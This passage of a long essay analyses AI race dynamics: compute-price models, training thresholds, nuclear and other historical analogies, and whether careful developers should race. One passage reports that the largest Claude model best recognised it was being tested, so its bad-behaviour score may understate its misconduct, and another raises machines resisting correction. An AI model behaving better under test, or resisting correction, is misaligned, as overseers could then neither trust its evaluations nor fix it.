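where X_p and X_s are the compute it spends on each. B and A are its skill at turning compute into performance and safety, while β and α set how quickly the two grow as it buys more. The last parameter, θ, is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, or roughly how fast the difficulty gap widens with capability. Safety is expressed as odds, so s = 4 means odds of four to one against that developer causing a disaster, or an 80% chance that it doesn't.

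If compute gets cheaper and a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, s changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, the factor is 0.84, and an 80% chance of safety drops to 77%. With θ at 0.5 instead, the factor is 1.19 and the chance rises to 83%.

For identical competitors, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive compute makes the race safer if θ is greater than α/β and more dangerous if θ is smaller. (One sentence in their introduction reverses this, but their equations and simulations both support the result as given here.) If safety gets steeply harder with capability, as Yudkowsky expects, cheaper compute makes the race more dangerous even if no new competitors join. If safety gets only a little harder, cheaper compute increases safety overall.

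Some early evidence on which case applies comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who published alignment scores for four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, the score for bad behaviour fell steadily from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This suggests a low θ for compute that developers use for initial training. But Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, so its score may understate its bad behaviour. Kaplan also warned that intense reinforcement learning can magnify small mistakes in how developers reward a model. Cheap compute may therefore be fairly safe or quite dangerous, depending on which kind of training developers use it for.

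### Whom to subsidise

A government or cloud company could also charge developers different prices. In the model, a large enough discount for a single developer can make the probability of disaster arbitrarily small. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can win easily and use the rest of its compute for safety. A small discount may make disaster more likely, because it intensifies the race without settling who wins. The result assumes that the prize is fixed. A developer that valued extra performance for its own sake would use some of the discount to improve performance.

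Suppose one developer is better than the other at turning compute into performance, and the subsidy is too small to end the race. If θ is low and either developer could cause a disaster, it is better to help the weaker one, because it would otherwise cut corners to keep up. If θ is fairly high, it is safer to help the stronger one, which can then relax a little. If θ is very high, it is safer to help neither.

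Helping the more careful developer works when it is much more careful than its rivals, but this earlier finding holds only if the winner alone can cause a disaster and being careful means believing that safety is expensive. If being careful instead means having more to lose from a disaster, subsidising the less careful rival is often safer. Once ahead, the rival feels less pressure to cut corners, and the careful developer won't cut many to catch up. A government would therefore need to know why a company is careful before deciding whether to help it, and that is hard to find out.

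Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer for many combinations of parameters but did not prove them. The developers in their model also can't enter or leave the race, so the model omits the access effect. With a low θ, cheaper compute could make each existing developer safer and still raise the total risk by letting in newcomers. The subsidy that works best in the model also produces the kind of monopoly that supporters of broad access fear.

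### Who has the compute now

Very few developers can afford to work at the frontier. Second Thoughts counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions of dollars needed to develop a cutting-edge model, and considers that two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, set the pace. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) puts the total of four OpenAI compute contracts at about $710 billion, payable over several years. That is roughly 14 times the company's current annual revenue.

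The hardware is also easy to find. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate from Kokotajlo's group that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres, which governments could require their owners to declare. The estimate doesn't cover how many owners there are, but Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that a small number of cloud companies probably owned a large part of this compute. A careless developer could rent from those companies instead of owning a data centre, but they can ask who the customer is and switch the machines off.

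But these sums cover years of experiments, failed attempts and service to customers, as well as the training runs that produce finished models. A single run can cost much less. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of its leading models in early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Thousands of organisations could afford a run at that price.

Discovering how to build an AGI may take resources that only a handful of companies have, but repeating the discovery takes much less once the method has spread through publication, theft or staff who change jobs. Today's concentration of compute therefore limits the number of Dr. Amorals who could discover the method themselves, but does less to limit those who wait for somebody else to do the research.

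### If algorithms matter more than chips

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 4 December 2026) presents data on Anthropic's models going back to 2023. Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in any single training run.

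An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 25,000 H100s would need about four months to perform 10²⁶ operations. That is a large project, but many companies and most governments could easily afford it.

Kaplan's account fits METR's finding that growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Developers have also made models much more capable without improving their initial training. After initial training, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text almost equally well, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which also takes compute, but someone who starts from open weights can skip the initial training.

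Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count as frontier models, but Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that such a threshold, used alone, misses some very capable ones (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, that tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress, after which the threshold would have to come down again.

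Anthropic hasn't published the exact numbers, so outsiders can't tell how far below the threshold each model was. But the company doesn't obviously gain from the disclosure. McCandlish said it would help competitors, and that a lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers because its training is unusually efficient.

Users of the forum LessWrong argued about the news the next day. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, thought it was really bad for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since unmonitored hardware might soon be enough to build something dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest ones. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so repeating it with methods three times as efficient would still take 10²⁶. Control depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, which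 could be well above what most models need.

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need enormous amounts of it to test ideas, generate training data and run reinforcement learning, so restricting a company's total compute should slow its discoveries. Limiting the size of single training runs is much less effective, especially against a developer who is copying others.

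Any fixed limit also becomes less effective over time. If the sixfold rate continued, the run that takes 25,000 chips today would take about 4,200 in a year, 700 in two years and 20 in four. By then, a limit low enough to stop a careless developer would apply to equipment that an ordinary university department could own.

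## Historical analogies and what they show

People who reason about a race to AGI often compare it with the race to build the atomic bomb. Scientists worried then, as some do now, that a hostile or reckless rival would finish first. But a comparison supports a conclusion about AGI only if the two cases are alike in the features that the conclusion depends on. Four questions help to check this:

- Was the safe version harder to build than the unsafe one?
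- Did a failure harm everyone, or mainly the builder?
- Was a key ingredient scarce?
- Did rivals know how much progress the others had made?

In Alexander's story of the bomb made from Model T parts, a safe bomb is much harder to build than an unsafe one, a failure harms everyone, nothing is scarce, and everybody has the same instructions. Alexander chose these features, so the story illustrates the argument against openness but isn't evidence for it.

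The real bomb took uranium and huge factories, and a badly designed one was likely to fizzle. Alexander notes in his Slate Star Codex essay that the United States mostly failed to press its advantage while it alone had nuclear weapons, that the Russians then stole the designs and other countries followed, and that things turned out "pretty okay". That outcome may owe a lot to luck. According to Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?*, President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

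### Szilárd's attempt at secrecy

Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If an atom hit by one neutron released two, those could hit other atoms, and the reaction would grow until it released enormous energy. Szilárd realised that this might make a bomb possible and told few people. He also applied for a patent and gave it to the British navy to keep it secret. Katja Grace later examined his efforts in a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk. It is unclear whether Szilárd wanted the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military, but Grace concluded that it did neither, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015).

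According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the German chemist Otto Hahn found in December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium atoms, and he published almost immediately. Only two people had thought of a chain reaction in the previous six years. After he published, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of it within about a week.

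Szilárd tried to persuade other physicists to keep their fission results secret. In March 1939 he met Fermi and Edward Teller in New York to decide whether to publish theirs. Fermi wanted to publish but went along with the majority. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused to hold back its results, and in April it published measurements showing that splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later, German scientists held a secret meeting on the subject. Grace concluded that the French article had led several powers to start weapons programmes.

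Ord uses Joliot-Curie's decision to publish to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can publish without the others' consent, the member most optimistic about publication decides for everyone, even if most of the group is against it. This resembles Alexander's warning that the most careless person will set the pace, but it doesn't require anyone to be careless, since Joliot-Curie only had to disagree with Szilárd about whether to publish.

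Other secrets lasted longer. At Szilárd's request, Fermi withheld his finding that graphite worked well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly, so they relied on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Secrecy alone doesn't explain the German mistake, because Soviet physicists had published an accurate measurement of graphite in a leading journal in 1940, which the Germans apparently never noticed. The Soviets also took three years to notice an American article on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium.

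Secrecy could also give information away. The Soviets worked out that the United States must be building a bomb when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals. On 12 August 1945, the US government published the Smyth Report, its official account of the project, which mistakenly mentioned a problem that could shut down a reactor. The second edition left the sentence out. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and learned from the omission that the problem was important.

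Rivals did not reliably notice published methods. One article prompted several governments to act within weeks, while other articles that would have saved them years went unread. Developers today probably can't count on rivals overlooking a dangerous paper, since those rivals can have AI search the literature.

### The German programme

Many scientists worked on the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists in exile in Britain, calculated that a bomb might take only a pound or two of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. They advised the British government to start work quickly, because only a similar bomb could deter a German one.

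Their calculation may have mattered more than the famous letter in which Einstein and Szilárd warned President Roosevelt in August 1939. Roosevelt set up a committee, which achieved little for three years. Grace found no sign that it caused the later acceleration. In 1941 the physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to ask why the Americans hadn't responded to a British report on the bomb. The committee's head had filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Oliphant and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence then pressed for a larger programme, and from 1942 to 1945 the United States spent more than a hundred times as much as it had in the previous three years.

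By then Germany had decided against an all-out effort. In June 1942, Hitler's armaments chief and physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany was short of workers and materials. Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) that the US Manhattan Project never needed to deter a German bomb and mainly made nuclear weapons arrive sooner. They accept that the scientists, given what they knew in 1942, were right to start.

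Ord takes the German threat more seriously, even with hindsight. The German government supported the research before the US government did, and it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the Americans spent on the bomb. In April 1942, German physicists showed that a test reactor could produce more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. A rival's programme can be a real danger even if it fails, as Germany's did. The failure had a lot to do with the mistake about graphite and with the many scientists the Nazis had driven out of the country.

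The United States and Britain did surprisingly little spying on the German project, although fear of it was their main reason for racing. With so little intelligence, some leading physicists worried in 1943 that Germany already had a working reactor and might poison the Allies' food with radioactive material, so they began theoretical work on doing the same to the Germans. They stopped when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try it.

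Better intelligence would have helped the side that had it, but Ord thinks the Germans would probably have expanded their own programme if they had known in 1942 how much progress the Americans were making. This agrees with the race models described earlier, in which competitors are less careful when a rival is close.

The Manhattan Project continued after the Allies learned, by late 1944, that Germany had abandoned its attempt to build a bomb. Joseph Rotblat seems to have been the only scientist to leave for that reason. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July. Szilárd and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. The petition never reached him, and Leslie Groves, the project's military head, dismissed many of the signers. James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of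 state, had told Szilárd that Congress would want to know what the two billion dollars spent on the project had achieved.

Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a study of why these scientists had so little influence, and draws the lesson that people who want to affect an institution's decisions need to understand how it works. A company that joins an AI race because of one dangerous rival could have similar trouble stopping once that rival drops out, because by then it will have investors, staff and contracts that give it other reasons to continue.

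### The check on igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, the atomic bomb seemed closest to the one Alexander imagined. Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything that had happened on Earth, and he wondered whether it could start a reaction in the air or the sea that would spread and burn the whole planet. If so, a single test could kill everyone, whichever country carried it out.

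Oppenheimer took this to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi rule than risk ending humanity. The physicists immediately did more calculations, which convinced them the reaction was impossible. It had looked possible only because Teller had made very cautious assumptions.

The Manhattan Project's check on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere is good evidence that a danger shared by all can make a racer stop to assess the risk, even against an opponent as frightening as Nazi Germany. But the check took only some calculation and did not require a different bomb, so it is weak evidence of what a team would do if safety took an extra year. We also don't know whether the project would have stopped if the calculation had shown a serious danger. Compton's account is a recollection, and governments might have overruled him.

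Ord also doubts that the check was good enough. Wartime secrecy prevented anyone outside the project from reviewing it, and the reviewers all wanted their country to have the bomb. In 1954, Los Alamos scientists made a serious mistake in a somewhat similar calculation for the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test. They assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the bomb, would not contribute to the explosion. It did, and the bomb was three times as powerful as predicted.

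Ord suggests that a second team should have examined the risk of ignition independently. If each team had a one in twenty chance of missing a fatal mistake, both would miss it only one time in 400. That holds only if the teams don't share the same wrong assumption, and two teams might well have shared the one about lithium-7.

German scientists had a similar worry. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the German programme, couldn't promise that a chain reaction would stay under control. According to Speer, Hitler was not pleased by the idea but sometimes joked that the scientists might one day set the globe on fire.

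### Four years of monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Ord gives these dates, and those for two later weapons, based on a longer table in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Lag | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 4 years | Britain, 1952 |
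| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1 year | Britain, 1957 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1 year | Britain, 1968 |

Some of these lags depend on what counts as success. The Soviet fusion test of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the first true Soviet fusion bomb came in 1955, three years after the American one. The missile dates seem to refer to missiles in service, but the Soviet Union was the first to test one successfully, in August 1957, 15 months before the United States. Britain bought its missiles from the United States.

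The four-year lag would probably have been longer without spies. Soviet agents supplied perhaps 10,000 pages of documents, including a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and historians often estimate that this saved the Soviets one to two years. Ord infers that a developer as secure as Los Alamos, the secret laboratory where the Americans designed the bomb, would still lose its key ideas within about two months to two years. If that is right, developers have to do the safety work while they build a powerful AI, rather than afterward during their lead.

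The most valuable secret about the atomic bomb may have been that it could be built. Before Hiroshima, any government that funded a bomb programme risked getting nothing for its money. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after the bombing. An AI company reveals the same kind of information whenever it releases a model with a new ability, even if it publishes nothing about how the model works.

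American officials expected the scarcity of uranium to protect their nuclear monopoly. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union would need a revolution in extraction techniques to use lower-grade ore. He compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. But the Soviets found uranium in Germany that let them start their first plutonium reactor about a year earlier, and low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control.

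Separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium was a bigger obstacle. It took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget, and the project employed 125,000 people at its peak. After the war, small teams in both countries built centrifuges that were about 50 times as efficient. Compute is similarly scarce today, and better algorithms are reducing that scarcity too.

The nuclear monopoly gave the United States less power than one might expect. Byrnes found that the bomb didn't help in negotiations with the Soviets. The country had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, so it could hardly have prevented a Soviet bomb without a major war. This history is a weak guide to what the owner of the only superintelligence could do, since the owner might be able to stop rivals without fighting them.

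### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the United States offered to give up its bombs if the world would accept international control of atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines why the offer failed.

A group that included Oppenheimer had written the original version, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. It proposed that an international authority own all uranium mines and operate every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that none would have a large advantage if the agreement collapsed. Countries could run power stations on "denatured" material that was useless for weapons. It isn't possible to denature material this way, though scientists at the time believed it was. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate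 punishment.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations, made it harsher by adding swift punishment for violators, which no country could escape by using its Security Council veto. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the Americans had given up anything. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its research, and that the plan required it to reveal both. The Soviets proposed instead that all atomic bombs be destroyed within three months of a treaty. In December, ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

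Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have revealed so much that the Soviets would have felt exposed to attack. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, and many American officials didn't fear an arms race because they expected to stay ahead for years. The experts' forecasts were also poor. Zaidi recounts in *Technological Internationalism and World Order* that David Lilienthal, a sponsor of the report on which the plan was based, later concluded that atomic energy had not turned out as he and others had expected.

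In some ways, AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies develop it, it is useful throughout the economy, and a training run is less conspicuous than a nuclear test. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country has enough to retaliate after any attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau for AI. On the other hand, an American president could believe that keeping the bomb made the country safer, while a leader who expected AGI to escape its developer would have less reason to keep it.

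Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than giving one authority a monopoly. Governments eventually agreed to something like this when they founded the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957.

### Haste, cheating and restraint

The space race is a better test of whether rivalry leads people to cut corners. In January 1967, three American astronauts died when fire broke out in their Apollo 1 capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, which was lighter and simpler than a mixture of gases, and the hatch opened inwards and took too long to unlock. Three months later, the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when Soyuz 1's parachute failed. All three uncrewed tests of the spacecraft had gone wrong, but officials still launched it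 with Komarov aboard.

Haste may not fully explain either accident, since NASA had used pure oxygen on earlier flights without a fire. But making a spacecraft safer took time and added weight, and both countries were in a hurry. Both accepted these risks even though a failure would harm their own side, perhaps because the officials who set the schedule were not the people in the capsule. Afterwards, both stopped crewed flights for at least 18 months and redesigned their spacecraft, which they could not have done if the first serious accident had killed everyone.

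The Soviet biological weapons programme is an example of what can happen when rivals don't know each other's progress. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning them. The United States destroyed its weapons, but Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* describes how Soviet leaders thought the Americans were ahead in genetics, assumed they would cheat, and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. This fear may have been only part of their motive, but the treaty had no inspections that could have corrected the mistake. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people living nearby.

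Scientists themselves paused some research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In July 1974, eleven American researchers asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that might create dangerous microbes. Everyone seems to have observed the pause until the following February, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

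The 1974–75 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments is the best precedent for a voluntary pause, but conditions were unusually good. The field was small, most of its members depended on public money, the pause was short, and there was little commercial competition until later. In 1977, teams in San Francisco and at Harvard were competing to clone the insulin gene. The San Francisco team used a ring of DNA that the US authorities had not yet certified as safe, then destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved one. The rules still had some force, but the value of the prize had made them harder to follow.

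Aviation shows how long it can take to make something safe even when nearly everyone wants it to be. About one commercial flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident, according to Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. Deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold, a decline of about 9% a year. To achieve the same improvement in five years, the industry would have had to cut the rate by 60% a year.

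The essay says AI is harder because developers don't have 50 years and can't judge success by a single outcome such as a safe landing. Aviation also became safer partly because investigators could study each crash, publish what they found and have the remaining aircraft modified. That works only if people are still able to learn from a failure after it happens.

### When calling something a race creates one

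So far, these cases have mostly involved governments that believed they were in a race. Alexander's 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* objects that most important technologies had no lasting winner. Edison got rich from electricity, but the balance of power didn't change, and every developed country now has electricity. If AI is no more important than electricity, cars or computers, there is little reason to fear that another country will "win" it.

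A commenter on Astral Codex Ten replied that all three had been races. The commenter argued that the United States led the world in cars from about 1900 until the 1960s, and that by the Second World War it had more trucks than horses, while Germany had more horses. Other readers answered that this was because Germany had less industry and less oil. A temporary lead can matter a great deal if a war happens during it, but a country's lead in one technology is hard to separate from its general wealth.

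Alexander's examples also depend on AI being a normal technology, and therefore on takeoff being slow enough for others to catch up, so they don't refute the view that superintelligence will arrive within months of AGI.

A race can also begin because people think there already is one. The fears of a missile gap and a German bomb both turned out to be mistaken, and Belfield adds the "bomber gap" as another example. In the mid-1950s, US intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviets had only 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and never produced more than 93. Because of design flaws, the M-4 couldn't reach the mainland United States.

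The earlier example of two developers, A and B, shows how talk alone could have this effect. When the harm from an untested AI was 6, A got 5 if both tested, 4 if only A skipped the tests, −6 if only B skipped them, and −1 if both did. If p is the chance that B will skip, A can expect 5 − 11p from testing and 4 − 5p from skipping. Testing is better for A only if p is below one in six.

If A thinks there is a 10% chance that B will skip testing, A tests. If a speech about an all-out race persuades A that the chance is 20%, A skips testing, even though B hasn't changed its plans. B may then hear that A is cutting corners and do the same. With a harm of only 3, both developers would skip testing whatever they heard. Race rhetoric is most dangerous when the developers would otherwise be willing to hold back.

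Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar argument in a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of an AI race. Talk of winning can do harm even if no one is racing, because it presents other countries as opponents and makes it harder to work with them on safety. It can also persuade those countries to start racing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article adds that AI is especially prone to this because progress is easy to fake. A country that pretends to have a powerful AI might cause others to spend heavily trying to match it.

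People who want to prevent a catastrophe can make this mistake too. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation in the late 1950s, stayed out of its generous pension scheme because he doubted he would live to collect. He and his colleagues believed they were saving the world from a Soviet lead in missiles, but the Soviets had no such lead. Belfield finds the atmosphere at RAND strikingly similar to that among people who work on AI risk today.

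Belfield chose these cases because the fears of a race were mistaken, so they don't show how often such fears are wrong. American officials made the opposite error about the first Soviet bomb, which some expected to take a decade. The lesson is to find out what a rival is doing before racing against it, since finding out may take far fewer resources than racing.

Those who want the United States to race to AGI still rely heavily on nuclear comparisons. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that the free world's survival will be at stake and that only nuclear weapons offer a comparable military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that such a race could undermine liberal democracy. Grace, in World Spirit Sock Puppet's *AI as a Trojan horse race*, instead compares the race to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Each horse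 may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so a city has no reason to want the biggest horse just because other cities are bringing theirs in.

### Which premises have a precedent

The table compares the answers to the four questions.

| Case | Safe version harder to build? | Who a failure harmed or could harm | Scarce ingredient? | Did rivals know each other's progress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined Model T bomb | Yes, much harder | Everyone | No | Yes |
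| Atomic bomb, 1939–1949 | Hardly | Mainly the builder, once ignition was ruled out | Yes, but less than the US thought | The Soviets knew a lot, the US and Germany little |
| Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1 | Yes | The crew | Yes, money and rockets | Partly |
| Soviet biological weapons | Somewhat | People nearby, perhaps many more | No | No |
| Recombinant DNA | Somewhat | Unknown at the time | No | Mostly |
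| Aviation | Yes | Passengers and crew | No | Mostly |

The table lists only accidental failures, so it excludes the deliberate use of weapons, even in a nuclear war that could harm everyone.

History, especially the space race, provides good evidence that rivalry leads people to cut corners. The evidence that methods reach rivals is even stronger, since no country kept the secret of a major weapon for long. Scarcity has delayed rivals but seldom stopped them. These precedents support the part of the argument about how people and organisations behave, which is probably much the same whatever they are building.

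Technologies are also commonly harder to build safely than unsafely. Making aircraft and spacecraft safe took considerable extra work, but engineers could do much of it after seeing what went wrong. None of these cases required developers to do a large amount of extra safety work before the first failure. Physicists had to check that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere before they tested a bomb, but that took only calculation.

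A fast takeoff has no close precedent. Plutonium is about three million times as explosive as TNT by weight, but Ord notes that an atomic bomb probably still cost more than the same explosive power in TNT. Building a large arsenal took years, and the bombs couldn't be used to design better ones. If AI does most of the research that improves AI, the lags of one to four years in past races may be a poor guide to how long a rival would need, or how far ahead the leader would be by then.

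No one has built a machine that was more capable than its makers and resisted their attempts to correct it. Zaidi and Dafoe expect the accident risks of AI to be harder to manage than those of nuclear weapons, because a bomb or a power plant doesn't adapt to what its operators do. Biology is a closer comparison because microbes evolve, although they don't make plans.

The lack of a precedent for accidental extinction is only weak evidence that it won't happen. We can only observe a history that humanity survived, so the record would contain no such accident even if the risk had been high. Evidence about whether AI could cause extinction by accident has to come from AI itself.

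## Whether a careful developer should race

People who feared that AGI might destroy humanity founded several of the companies that are now trying to build it. They reasoned that a careful developer could do more good inside the race than outside it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Someone will build AGI anyway.
2. We would be more careful than they would.
3. If we are ahead, we can spend our lead on safety.
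4. Our joining the race won't speed up the others enough to use up that lead.

Safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI, so to finish first, a careful developer has to be fast enough at everything else to make up for the time it spends on safety.

### Who has made the argument

In May 2015, about six months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman told Elon Musk in an email that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI at Y Combinator, with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. Altman stated the first premise and hinted at the second, but didn't discuss how Google might react.

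Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, explained in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) why it thought it had to work with the largest models. Some dangers may appear only in AI close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models, so a company far behind the frontier couldn't study either. On this view, a careful developer needs to be near the front even if it never gets far enough ahead to slow down for safety work.

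Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to countries in 2024. He wanted the United States to stay well ahead of China, partly because it could then give up some of its lead to do extra alignment work at the most dangerous moment.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to stop them. He proposed denying those countries chips and chip-making equipment for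 a few years, which would give democracies time to build AI more carefully. Shared laws would restrain the companies within democracies. By September he was calling on the leading companies to slow down.

### Will someone build it anyway?

The first premise is hard to dispute when applied to a single company. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. Few of these programmes could afford to work at the frontier today, but the companies that can would probably continue if any one of them stopped.

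A country's decision is different because its main rival may be waiting to see what it does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from the payoffs that supporters of a national race seem to assume, then revises them in three steps. The table shows one country's payoff in each situation.

| | Both hold back | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
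|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The winner may not dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings extra benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. The last row is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman also describe, in which a country does better by racing only if its rival races.

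In the third row, a country loses nothing by racing, because racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back and still better if the rival races. The case against racing therefore depends on the final step, which counts the benefits of joint safety research and agreed rules. Someone who doubts that rivals will ever cooperate could accept every earlier step and still race.

But the table may also make racing look too attractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower payoffs to account for danger only when both countries race, although they argue that racing is dangerous even for the winner. If a lone racer's payoff also fell by 1, it would be 2 in the third row, and holding back together would be better even without a bonus for cooperation.

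With the payoffs in the last row, a country does better by holding back, even if it isn't certain that its rival will too, as long as the chance that the rival races is below two in three. Katzke and Futerman assign 10 to each country if both hold back, 1 to each if both race, and 2 to a lone racer and 0 to its rival, which raises the limit to eight in nine. Both sets of payoffs are invented, so the limits are no more reliable than those numbers.

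Katzke and Futerman also show why a country might knowingly put humanity at risk. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build one. It considers that outcome as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about national survival then goes ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

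The 20% isn't fixed, however. The same government would do better to stop if American restraint or an agreement brought it below 10%, or if going ahead also created more than about a 10% chance of war with China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race, by persuading it that restraint is hopeless. In July 2025 they saw little sign that governments were in an all-out race, since staff still moved between countries and many leading models had open weights. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which would be odd if it believed it was racing for survival.

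If a rival did start racing, a country could still try to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that countries threaten to sabotage any project that is getting close to superintelligence, with missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but they don't know whether it would be worth the risk of nuclear escalation. The threat would also become less effective as better algorithms allowed developers to do without large data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless.

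Amodei's proposal also weakens his first premise. If the democracies can hold China back for years by denying it chips, then advanced AI depends on equipment that a few countries control. That dependence would also make an agreement to slow down easier to enforce.

### Would we be more careful?

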